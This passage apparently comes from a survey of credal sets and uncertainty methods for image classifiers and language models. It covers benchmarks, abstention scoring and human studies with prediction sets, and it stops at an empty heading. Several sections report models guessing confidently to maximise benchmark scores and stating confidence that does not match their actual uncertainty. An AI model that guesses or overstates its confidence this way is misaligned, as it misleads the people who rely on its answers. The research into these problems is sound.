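In November 2026, Hofman and colleagues compared more than 20 uncertainty methods on the same networks and data. Three of them, Hofman, Löhr and Hüllermeier, also developed the relative-likelihood ensemble and decalibration. Each ensemble had ten networks, and they ran the relative-likelihood ensemble only at α = 1. For credal sets, they used the maximum entropy in the set to reject doubtful cases and the difference between the maximum and minimum entropy to detect unfamiliar inputs.

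On ImageNet, the near unfamiliar collections contain objects that are easy to confuse with the 1,000 training classes. The far ones contain images of textures, plants and animals. The table gives the area under the accuracy–rejection curve and the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

| Method | ImageNet: rejection | Near | Far | CIFAR-10: rejection | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
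| Ordinary ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 1 | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.996 | 0.917 | 0.951 |
| Credal Bayesian network | 0.934 | 0.800 | 0.823 | 0.988 | 0.872 | 0.898 |
| Decalibration, α = 0.5 | 0.860 | 0.644 | 0.678 | 0.988 | 0.616 | 0.600 |

On ImageNet, the relative-likelihood ensemble trains ten networks but is only as good at rejecting doubtful cases as a single ordinary network. The ensemble takes its answers from its best-fitting network alone, so it gains no accuracy from averaging. The comparison therefore mostly reflects how well the uncertainty scores pick out mistakes, and the ensemble's sets did this no better than one network's own uncertainty. The ordinary ensemble did better, but it averages its predictions, so part of its lead may come from more accurate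 answers rather than better rejection.

At detecting unfamiliar inputs, however, both the relative-likelihood ensemble and the ordinary one clearly beat the single network on the far collections. The credal wrapper reuses the ordinary ensemble's trained networks, so any difference between those two comes from how they turn the predictions into a score. The wrapper is better than the ordinary ensemble at detection in all four columns, by 0.008 to 0.024. The credal score therefore seems to have a small advantage at detection, but it has none at rejection, where the wrapper does slightly worse on ImageNet and the same on CIFAR-10.

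Training the networks to relative-likelihood targets adds almost nothing to this. At α = 1, the method is within 0.006 of the wrapper in every column.

Decalibration scores below the single network in every column. Its intervals depend only on the network's probabilities, so its score can reorder the inputs but adds no new information about them. The entropy score's bias against sets near an even split probably makes the order worse. Several of the benchmark's authors also invented decalibration, so these poor results are some reassurance that the benchmark does not favor their method.

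The choice of score can matter more than the choice of method. Hofman and colleagues also rescored ordinary ensembles and similar methods with two alternatives to entropy. Rejection hardly changed, but the ordinary ensemble's AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 fell from 0.90 to 0.80 with a score that counts disagreement only when networks pick different top classes. Most networks agree on the top class for most inputs, familiar or not, and the score is then exactly zero.

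A third test in the benchmark, active learning, is closer to the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data could reduce. The system repeatedly chooses which examples people should label next, then trains again. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty should help if the scores are highest where labels are most useful. On CIFAR-10, the relative-likelihood ensemble's accuracy averaged 0.813 over the rounds, compared with 0.794 for a single network with randomly chosen examples. A single network that chose the examples where its two most likely classes were closest in probability did as well, at 0.815.

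On one artificial data set, the ensemble's average accuracy was 0.480, compared with 0.875 for the single network with random choices. Poor training of the ensemble could explain this gap just as well as poor choices could. But most of the other methods also failed to beat random choices on that data set, and across the methods total uncertainty was usually at least as good a guide as epistemic uncertainty.

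### Whether detection is the right test

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no adjustment of scores or ensembles will fix the detection of unfamiliar inputs. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its labels is right, not whether the input comes from a different source than the training data. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an airplane a dog if the airplane has whatever feature the network uses to separate the two. Conversely, a blurry photograph from the training source may deserve a very uncertain answer without being unfamiliar.

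For example, training on blood cells did not require the ensemble to learn what distinguishes a cell from a breast scan, so its members would not necessarily disagree on the scans.

Löhr and colleagues don't claim to resolve the problem, but they reply that their local method, unlike an ensemble, explicitly compares each new input with the training data, so its credal sets widen when the features don't match. This answers the complaint about label uncertainty, and the results on medical images support it.

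But Li and colleagues make a similar objection to feature-based methods. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to separate cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and a standard distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537. The local method would also have trouble here. If a dog's features lie among those of cats and the evidence is 30, all of it from cats, the lower probability of "cat" at α = 0.95 is 0.998. Under the rule from the section on decisions, the system would answer "cat" even if a wrong answer lost 500 times as much as a right answer gained.

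They also measured how much of the problem comes from the features themselves. They trained a simple classifier to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, using features from networks trained on ImageNet. A real detector couldn't be trained this way because it wouldn't have the unfamiliar images in advance. The classifier still made errors on the harder collections, so the features had lost some of the necessary information. Keeping only the most useful directions in the features raised a standard detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but those directions differed from one unfamiliar collection to the next, and a designer doesn't know which one the detector will encounter.

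For credal sets, the objection is right about what success at detecting unfamiliar inputs means. The data can settle the label of an unfamiliar input, such as a cat photographed with a new camera, while a rare kind of cat from the same source as the training data may deserve a wide set. A method that widened its sets for every change of camera would detect unfamiliar inputs well but be a nuisance to use. Failure at detection is more informative. If the sets for breast scans are narrower than those for blood cells, the networks in the ensemble can't represent all the models that fit the blood cells, because many of those models would disagree about the scans.

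## Experiments with language models

A CIFAR-10 classifier chooses among ten classes, but a language model answering in free text has no fixed list of answers. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and any text it could write is a possible answer. A credal set needs a probability for each answer, so someone first has to decide what counts as one answer.

This is difficult because many texts mean the same thing. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a model that assesses a patient. Under one prompt, "urgent review" has a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" has 0.15. Under a reworded prompt with the same information, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. Both phrases call for urgent action, and their combined probability is 0.60 under both prompts. Reporting a range of 0.20 to 0.45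 for "urgent review" would suggest doubt about the patient when only the wording is in doubt.

Retraining is also much more expensive. Researchers can train 20 small image networks to see where they disagree, but very few could afford to train 20 large language models from scratch.

### Five adapters on one frozen model

Credal Large Language Models, a method by Manchingal and colleagues, avoids most of that computation. It leaves a pretrained model unchanged and trains five small add-ons, called LoRA adapters, on question-answering data. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix of weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-4 adapter has about 33,000 numbers to learn instead of 17 million. Training one adapter takes about an hour on one graphics processor.

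The five adapters deliberately differ in rank (4, 8 or 16), in which parts of the model they modify and in learning rate. Each also trains on its own sample of the training questions, drawn with replacement, which leaves out more than a third of them. The experiments used three base models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The lowest and highest probabilities that the adapters give an answer form its interval. The system then applies interval dominance, which rules out any answer whose highest probability is below another answer's lowest. If only one answer remains, the system gives it; otherwise, it lists the remaining answers. Suppose the adapters give option B probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6. No other option can exceed 0.4 under any adapter, which is below B's minimum of 0.6, so the system answers "B". If the last adapter instead gave B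 0.3 and C 0.6, the system would list both.

For a multiple-choice question, each adapter processes the question once, and the system compares the probabilities the adapters assign to possible first tokens of the answer. Every token in the vocabulary is a candidate, but on at least 97% of questions only option letters remained after the comparison.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Open answers take more work, because adapters can agree on the answer and differ on how to write it. In one of the paper's examples, a passage about the festival of Diwali ends with families preparing special holiday meals, and the question is what they make for the event. These are the probabilities of the two likeliest first tokens:

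| First token | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Adapter 3 | Adapter 4 | Adapter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| special | 0.684 | 0.029 | 0.245 | 0.925 | 0.938 |
| Special | 0.222 | 0.847 | 0.666 | 0.046 | 0.013 |

The interval for "special" runs from 0.029 to 0.938, almost as wide as the one for an untested coin, although the adapters disagree only about a capital letter. The method therefore compares complete answers, in four steps:

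1. It extends partial answers one token at a time, recording each adapter's probability for each of them. It drops a partial answer if its highest probability is below the lowest probability of some finished answer. It follows at most eight partial answers at once, up to 32 tokens.
2. It asks every adapter whether two finished answers give the same answer to the question, and merges them only if all five find "yes" at least as likely as "no".
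3. For each adapter, it adds up the probabilities of all the wordings in a group.
4. Each adapter also has some probability left for answers that the search never wrote out. The method adds this remainder to the upper probability of every group.

In the Diwali example, the search found five wordings, including "special food" and "special holiday meals", and all the adapters put them in one group. The group's probability was between 0.776 and 0.872, which left between 0.128 and 0.224 for answers the search had not found. No other meaning could have a probability above 0.224, so the system committed to this one, which was correct.

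Step 4 is cautious because it allows for the possibility that all the unwritten answers support the same rival. It makes a large difference on CoQA, a collection of questions about short passages. Without it, Llama would have answered 66% of the questions instead of 40%, and its accuracy would have been 90% instead of 95%. About four in five of the additional answers would have been right.

The grouping makes some mistakes. On 38% of 500 development questions, some group contained both an answer that matched the reference and one that did not. Manchingal and colleagues inspected 40 of these cases. In 31 of them, the answer marked as not matching was in fact equivalent to the reference, such as "Five" for "5". Seven were real errors, such as merging "a friend of his" with "a man named Stephens". That suggests wrong merges on about 7% of questions.

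### Adapters without a likelihood threshold

The method does not select adapters by their likelihood, so there is no α, and an adapter that fits the training data badly counts as much as the one that fits best. The adapters are plausible only in the sense that a competent engineer might have trained any of them.

This changes what a wide interval means. The coin's interval narrowed as the tosses accumulated, but an interval from five adapters could stay wide however much data there was, for example because one adapter had an unsuitable learning rate. Manchingal and colleagues fairly describe the adapters as a sensitivity analysis over fine-tuning choices, and they acknowledge that disagreement among them does not fully measure reducible ignorance. But they also describe the surviving answers as those the evidence "still licenses", which is too strong because nobody has checked the five adapters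 against the evidence.

The two readings can differ widely, as they do on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. When Gemma had to answer from memory, the system committed to an answer on 45.6% of questions. When Gemma also had a passage to consult, the system's best answer was right more often (83% instead of 76%), but it committed on only 1.2% of questions. Manchingal and colleagues attribute this low rate to formatting, since one adapter had learned to write in lower case like the reference answers while the others used capitals.

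Adding a likelihood threshold would not be simple. Measuring each adapter's fit would take only one pass through the training data, but the definition of relative likelihood is as strict here as it was for images, so any ordinary α would probably exclude all but one adapter.

Training on different samples answers Jiménez and colleagues' objection to ensembles that vary only the random seed. But these adapters differ in several ways at once, and Manchingal and colleagues did not train ensembles that varied only the seed or only the sample, so the experiments can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the data.

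### Results with five adapters

On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, the system committed to an answer on 73–91% of questions and was right on 89–98% of those. Manchingal and colleagues also sorted the questions into 30 groups by the midpoint of the chosen answer's interval. In 24 of the groups, the accuracy fell inside the group's average interval, but the intervals were 0.40 to 0.48 wide on average across the groups, so an accuracy could easily fall inside one. In each of the six combinations of model and data set, the most confident group held 58–88% of the questions, and in four of the six its accuracy was one or two percentage points below the interval.

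The clearest result comes from replacing the CoQA passage with a different one, so that the text no longer supports the answer. Each test had 250 questions.

| Base model | Answer rate, right passage | Accuracy | Answer rate, wrong passage | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.6% | 96% | 3.6% | 3 of 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.4% | 95% | 3.6% | 2 of 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.8% | 91% | 7.6% | 6 of 19 |

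The system rarely answers from the wrong passage, but when it does, the answer is usually wrong. Its lower probability, which is meant to be a guaranteed minimum, does not protect against these errors.

Most of this caution comes from having five adapters, however their predictions are used. A simpler system averages the predictions and answers when the average is confident enough. With its cutoff set to give the same answer rate on the right passages, it answered at most 8% of questions about the wrong passages. A single model without adapters answered up to 16%.

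The next table compares the credal method with averaging when each answers only the 80% of questions with its highest confidence scores. Each cell gives the credal method's accuracy first and then averaging's, using whichever of averaging's two confidence scores did better.

| Data | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.850, 0.845 | 0.845, 0.840 | 0.825, 0.790 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 0.915, 0.920 | 0.920, 0.940 | 0.860, 0.905 |
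| TriviaQA from memory | 0.845, 0.835 | 0.865, 0.850 | 0.620, 0.660 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.998, 0.995 | 0.980, 0.968 | 0.980, 0.978 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.953, 0.950 | 0.890, 0.853 | 0.938, 0.940 |

On CoQA with Gemma, the gap of 0.005 is a single question, with 170 of 200 right instead of 169. Averaging does better in five of the fifteen cells. The bounds have a larger advantage at recognising a replaced TriviaQA passage with Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.882 compared with 0.723 for the better averaging score. With Qwen, averaging is better at this too.

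Manchingal and colleagues say the method's main practical advantage is that it needs no cutoff, whereas an averaging system needs someone to choose one. But interval dominance behaves almost exactly like a cutoff of 0.5 on the lower probability, as the section on decision rules explained. An engineer could also give the averaging system a cutoff of 0.5 without tuning it.

The whole procedure takes 12 to 24 seconds per CoQA question. Semantic entropy, a popular alternative that samples 16 answers from one model and measures how much their meanings vary, takes two or three seconds.

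### Errors that all the adapters share

Five adapters are a small sample of those an engineer might have trained, so Manchingal and colleagues expect the intervals to be too narrow. In their tests on CoQA, using four adapters instead of two raised the share of lists that contained the right answer from 84% to 90%, and a fifth did not raise it further. As with the 20 image networks, this shows only that more adapters of the same kind would add little.

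All five adapters also share the same frozen base model. If its original training data contained a false claim, every adapter may repeat it, which would make the interval narrow around the wrong answer. Training more adapters on the same base would not fix this.

Agreement among the plausible models also does not show whether a request is safe. The paper compares 250 harmful requests with 250 ordinary instructions. With Gemma, the system committed to an answer on 97% of the harmful requests and 38% of the ordinary ones. The figures were 72% and 30% with Llama, and 33% and 23% with Qwen. On harmful requests, the system committed to refusals, which the base models' safety training had made the standard response. A filter that treated disagreement as a sign of danger would therefore have flagged the ordinary instructions more often than the harmful requests.

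### Belief in sets of tokens

A single random-set language model can define a credal set. An ordinary language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, but *Random-Set Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that outputs degrees of belief for sets of tokens. These beliefs are lower probabilities, so together they define a credal set. For instance, the model can assign a belief of 1 to "cat or dog" and 0 to each word separately, which gives each word a probability interval from 0 to 1.

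A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 2 to the power 32,000 subsets, far too many to list, so the method uses the training data to choose a limited number of them. In training, the target for a set is 1 if the set contains the token that came next, and 0 otherwise.

These targets never require the model to be imprecise. Suppose "cat" and "dog" each follow a certain phrase half the time. The average target is then 0.5 for "cat", 0.5 for "dog" and 1 for the pair, and a model that matched these averages exactly would give each word a probability of 0.5, with an interval of zero width. That is correct for a familiar phrase, but the targets don't require a wide interval for an unfamiliar one either, so any width there depends on how the network happens to generalise.

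*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) describes a version based on Llama 2 and trained on CoQA and OpenBookQA. At each step, it converts the beliefs into an ordinary probability distribution and picks the next token from that. The credal set can supply an uncertainty score but does not determine what the model writes. Because the set is defined over tokens, a disagreement over whether to write "special" or "Special" would still look like ignorance.

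### Credal sets for stories

Some questions, such as how to continue a story, have no right answer. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann, 2025) used 500 story prompts, each continued by ten different people. Four language models each wrote ten continuations per prompt under each of five sampling settings, 100,000 stories in all.

For each prompt, they scored how much the ten stories differed in meaning, vocabulary and grammar. They treated each prompt's three scores as a point in space and called the convex hull of the 500 points a credal set. This set differs from the other credal sets in this subject because its members are diversity scores rather than probability distributions over answers.

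The best match between a model's hull and the human one was 0.434 on a scale from 0 to 1, for Gemma-2B at a low sampling temperature. The hulls of the two models trained to follow instructions averaged 172% of the human hull's volume, and those of the two base models averaged 49%. Even a perfect match could be misleading, because the hull pools all the prompts. A model could vary on prompts where people agree and repeat itself on prompts where they differ, and still match the human hull.

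Garces Arias and colleagues also attribute 39% to 72% of the variation to epistemic uncertainty, by which they mean the share that comes from changing the sampling settings. The user chooses those settings, and neither more stories nor more training data would reduce their effect. The study shows how varied models' writing is, but it doesn't measure what the data leave undecided.

### Asking the model for a range

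The approach that takes the least compute is to ask the model to state a range of probabilities. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and a list of candidate answers. For each answer, the prompt requests the smallest "plausible" probability and the largest "defensible" one. If the lower probabilities add up to more than 1, the program prompts the model again.

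The uncertainty for the whole question is one minus the sum of the lower probabilities. England and Wales jointly hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, so the question of which country hosted it has two defensible answers. A model with this information might assign each a lower probability of 0.45, for an uncertainty of 0.1, while a model with no information about the host should assign every answer a lower probability of 0, for an uncertainty of 1. If asked for single probabilities, both models might assign England and Wales 50% each.

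It is hard to test whether the stated range reflects ignorance, since nobody knows exactly what a model has learned. Yang and colleagues therefore built a task in which they controlled how much information the model had. A hidden rule scrambles a word by replacing its letters and moving them along, and the model has to infer the rule from examples in the prompt. The task also turns each output letter into lower case with some probability. More examples reduce the model's uncertainty about the rule, but they cannot make the random choice of case predictable.

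With 80 examples, GPT-5-mini's single stated uncertainty rose as the capitals became more random, while its stated ranges stayed about the same width. When the randomness was fixed and the number of examples increased, the ranges narrowed as the model's errors fell, but the single uncertainty stayed high. It is sensible for a single number to stay high here, because if each letter has a 25% chance of being lower case, even someone who knows the rule can predict a four-letter output exactly only 32% of the time.

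This experiment is the best evidence that a stated range can track ignorance, because it varied ignorance and chance separately. But it used only one small model and one kind of puzzle, and the information was missing from the prompt, which showed how many examples the model had. Gaps in training data are harder for a model to detect.

The tests on ordinary questions are less convincing. Yang and colleagues took only the questions with a single right answer from three collections and measured how well each kind of report separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC scores.

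| Model and questions | One stated confidence | Confidence after listing four answers | Stated range | Spread over five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.880 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.793 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.786 | 0.747 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.703 | 0.730 | 0.698 |
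| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.598 |

Asking for a range works about as well as asking for a single number with GPT-5, but better with Gemini, by 0.04 to 0.05. Part of that gain may come from considering several candidate answers, since asking for four candidates and then a single confidence produces some of the same improvement.

Even Gemini's gain does not show that the width contains information beyond the model's ordinary confidence. A range that starts at 0.95 can be at most 0.05 wide, while one that starts at 0.5 can be up to 0.5 wide. A model could therefore do well on this test by stating wide ranges whenever its ordinary confidence is low, or by copying people, who hedge more about obscure subjects. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that models' stated confidence mimics their training text and does not reflect their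 actual uncertainty. In tests on two models, Dixon found that the probabilities of the phrases a model might use were a better guide than the number it printed.

AUROC also ignores whether the stated probabilities are accurate. A model that stated 0.98 to 0.99 for its right answers and 0.90 to 0.95 for its wrong ones would get a perfect score. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) tests accuracy in a related task, where models state intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals contained it at most 44% of the time for every combination of model and reasoning effort tested. Conformal prediction corrected this by making the intervals two to five times wider, but it needed at least 15 questions with known answers for each model and subject.

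Another approach is to ask the model for a probability and then for its confidence in that probability, as one prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) does. The model can then report 50% with low confidence for an untested coin. But the same prompt also requires a probability "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES", which rules out abstaining.

None of these prompts compares models by their fit to data. A single model produces both ends of the range, not a set of plausible models. The last column of the table uses five samples from the same model, but their spread comes from random sampling, not from alternative ways of fitting the data. A stated range is best treated as a forecast, which is useful if it proves reliable on questions with known answers.

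### Much larger models

The arithmetic in Credal Large Language Models works for a model of any size because it only takes minimums and maximums, but the measured rates may not hold for larger models. A larger model will usually answer more questions correctly, so its adapters may agree more often simply because they are right. But they may also agree because small changes to a large frozen model leave its mistakes in place. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models trained from different seeds agree more than smaller ones, even though those models did not share weights. The credal experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion weights, so they cannot show which effect would dominate in a model many times larger.

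Long answers are a more definite obstacle. The tests stopped at 32 tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 32-token answer has a probability of 0.72, but a 1,000-token answer has a probability of about 0.00004. Nearly all the probability would then belong to answers that the search never generated, and the system would almost never commit. The model could reason at length and the method could be applied only to a short final answer, but each of the five adapters would have to reason separately, which would take about five times as much computation. If they all used the same chain of reasoning, they would tend to give its conclusion even when the reasoning was wrong.

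Only the method based on stated ranges has results from much larger models. GPT-5 gained almost nothing from it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained a little. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* found that more capable models gave better estimates, but extra reasoning did not reliably help. The 44% ceiling applied to all the models it tested. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning, a standard part of training such models, can make their stated confidence less accurate. Garces Arias and colleagues found only a weak relation between a model's size and how well it matched human variety, but they tested only four models, the largest of them Llama-3.1-8B, so their result gives no evidence about larger ones.

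One of Yang and colleagues' smaller experiments suggests a way to avoid relying on a single base model. They asked three different OpenAI models for the probability of each possible output in the scrambling task, and used the lowest and highest as the ends of an interval. The width of that interval predicted which outputs were correct much better than the average of the three probabilities did. Models from different companies would share fewer mistakes than five adapters on one base, and the method needs no access to their weights. But they would still have learned from much of the same public text, so a common falsehood in that text could produce a narrow interval however many models were used.

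## Deployed assistants and the people who use them

A single prompt can get a range of probabilities from a language model, but no leading assistant reports ranges or credal sets by default. Developers ask their models to express doubt in words instead. In the 2025 versions of its *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The models may give percentages or intervals if a user requests them, but should otherwise use ordinary language. In the constitution it released in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to acknowledge what they don't know and to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have.

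OpenAI's ranking places abstaining above a wrong answer but doesn't specify by how much, so a model can't use it to decide whether to answer at 60% confidence or only at 90%. That decision depends on κ, the loss from a wrong answer relative to the gain from a right one. Neither document contains an instruction for a model to distinguish a random outcome from one it has no information about.

### How often current models decline

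*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models get 3,000 questions and can't use a search engine or other tools. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer, so κ is 1.

At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, at 68%. The firm also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, which was 11% for Carbon. From these figures we can estimate how often Carbon and Fable 5.1 were right, were wrong or abstained, and how they would have scored at other values of κ.

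| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Score at κ = 0 | κ = 1 | κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | −20 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one, and Carbon is better otherwise. The last column holds only if both models would give the same answers whatever the penalty. A model told that the penalty was 4 might decline to answer more often.

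Newer models don't always abstain more. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 in September on an earlier version of the benchmark. The model attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right, so it declined only about one in five of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. It gave about 1.8 percentage points more right answers than its predecessor, Fable 5, and 1.8 points more wrong ones. The two models score the same at κ = 1, and Fable 5 scores higher at any larger κ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same change in Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. According to The Decoder's news report *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 5 had also risen, by 14 points to 50%, because the model answered more often when unsure.

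By contrast, the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Astra was more cautious, yet it also answered 4 percentage points more of the questions correctly.

The hallucination rate is a poor guide on its own, because a model can achieve a very low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Among the large models, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in November, at 4%, but it was outside the top three on the net score. By the arithmetic above, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

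Progress over the year was nevertheless large. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. Gemini 3 Pro then reached 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported, and only four of 40 models had a positive score. The jump from 13 to 54 probably understates the change, because in October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores.

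### The incentive to guess

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining, even when p is 1%. On 100 four-option questions, a model that has no information about the answers scores about 25 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining.

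Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this to explain why false answers survive training. The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model that has learned to match the text to give false answers for at least about a fifth of the birthdays. It could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but then it would no longer match the text.

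Later training could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose among models by their benchmark scores, and nearly all of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for abstaining. An OpenAI post that accompanied the paper compared two of the company's models on a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The older model is ahead on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of one point per wrong answer, it scores −51 and the newer one −4.

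Kalai and colleagues propose adding a sentence to the instructions of existing benchmarks to tell the model that it should answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, and that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the cost rule from the section on decisions, with κ = t/(1 − t), so a target of 0.8 means a penalty of 4. Testers can then run the same model at several targets and check that it abstains more as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues think separate hallucination tests are not enough, since a developer who does well on one still loses points on all the other benchmarks.

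The proposal would give a model a reason to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but it uses only single probabilities. At t = 0.8, a model should abstain on both the fair coin and the untested one, and it gets 0 points for each. The grading gives no extra credit for reporting which coin it faces.

### What has been tried since

Artificial Analysis, which publishes a widely cited ranking of models, has partly adopted the idea. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a 10% weight in the firm's overall index of model ability, and one minus the hallucination rate a 5% weight. A developer who wants a high rank now has some reason to teach models to abstain.

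The formula can lower a model's score when it answers one more question correctly. Suppose a model answers 68 of 100 questions correctly and 22 incorrectly, and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 22/32, and it scores 8.36 out of a possible 15 points. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, and its other responses stay the same, its accuracy rises to 69%, but its hallucination rate rises to 22/31 and its score falls to 8.35. The net score doesn't have this defect.

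Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, build the reward for abstaining into the system itself. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention a fixed reward r. The best policy is to abstain whenever the chance of ending up right is below r, so r serves the same purpose as Kalai and colleagues' target t. A small added network estimates that chance from the model's internal state after every token, and the system stops the model partway through its reasoning if the estimate falls too low. Stopping early also saves the computation that the rest of the attempt would have used.

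The model Phi-3 answered 16% of hard mathematics problems correctly when it had to answer all of them. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the baseline methods. For Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best baseline.

Those figures also show that the abstentions withheld some correct answers. Phi-3 would have been right on about 11% of the problems where the system stopped it, and Qwen2.5 on about 38%. Whether withholding those answers is worthwhile depends on r, but few users would want a tutor that answers only one question in ten.

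In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) also argue that tests which require an answer encourage guessing. They apply abstention to scientific claims, using a system that breaks each claim into conditions, such as the population studied and the direction of the effect, and checks each condition against the available evidence. The six language models they tested differed little in raw accuracy, but letting the system withhold its least confident verdicts substantially reduced its error rate.

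The system can return "not enough information" as a verdict, and it can separately abstain because its confidence in any verdict is low. A user could act on the first by looking for more evidence. However, the confidence score comes from whichever essential condition has the most one-sided evidence. If the evidence strongly supports one condition but barely bears on another, the score is still high. A lower bound over all the essential conditions would be closer to the idea behind credal sets.

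### Lists of candidate labels

Experiments with people have mostly used conformal sets, which are lists of labels that contain the right one at a chosen rate. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered randomised trial in which people classified images and text. Some participants saw conformal sets, which are longer for harder cases, and others saw fixed-length lists that contained the right label equally often. People with the conformal sets were more accurate, so varying the length helped.

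Conformal sets compare less favourably with a single answer. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, showed people either a conformal set, the model's best guess or its top few guesses. On easy images the sets were no better than the alternatives and sometimes worse. They helped most on images from a different source than the training data, especially when the sets were short. A set can stop people from following a wrong first guess, so it helps little when that guess is nearly always right.

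People are also not very good at deciding when to overrule a list. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024), 2,751 participants classified images, and those who had to choose from the list did better than those who could pick a label outside it. But if the lists contain the right label 95% of the time, everyone who has to choose from them will be wrong in the other 5% of cases, including some people who would have been right without help.

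Lists can also help some groups more than others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which lists tuned to contain the right label equally often for every group widened the differences in people's accuracy across groups. Making the lists equally long for every group worked better. A designer who sets one threshold for everybody should therefore check how long the lists are for each group, as well as how often they contain the right label.

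These results apply to a credal set only after a decision rule has turned it into a shortlist. People choosing from "cat or dog" face the same task whether conformal prediction or interval dominance produced the list. But the experiments don't test the main thing a credal set adds, since no participant learned whether a list was long because the picture was ambiguous or because the model had been trained on few pictures like it.

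### Numerical ranges

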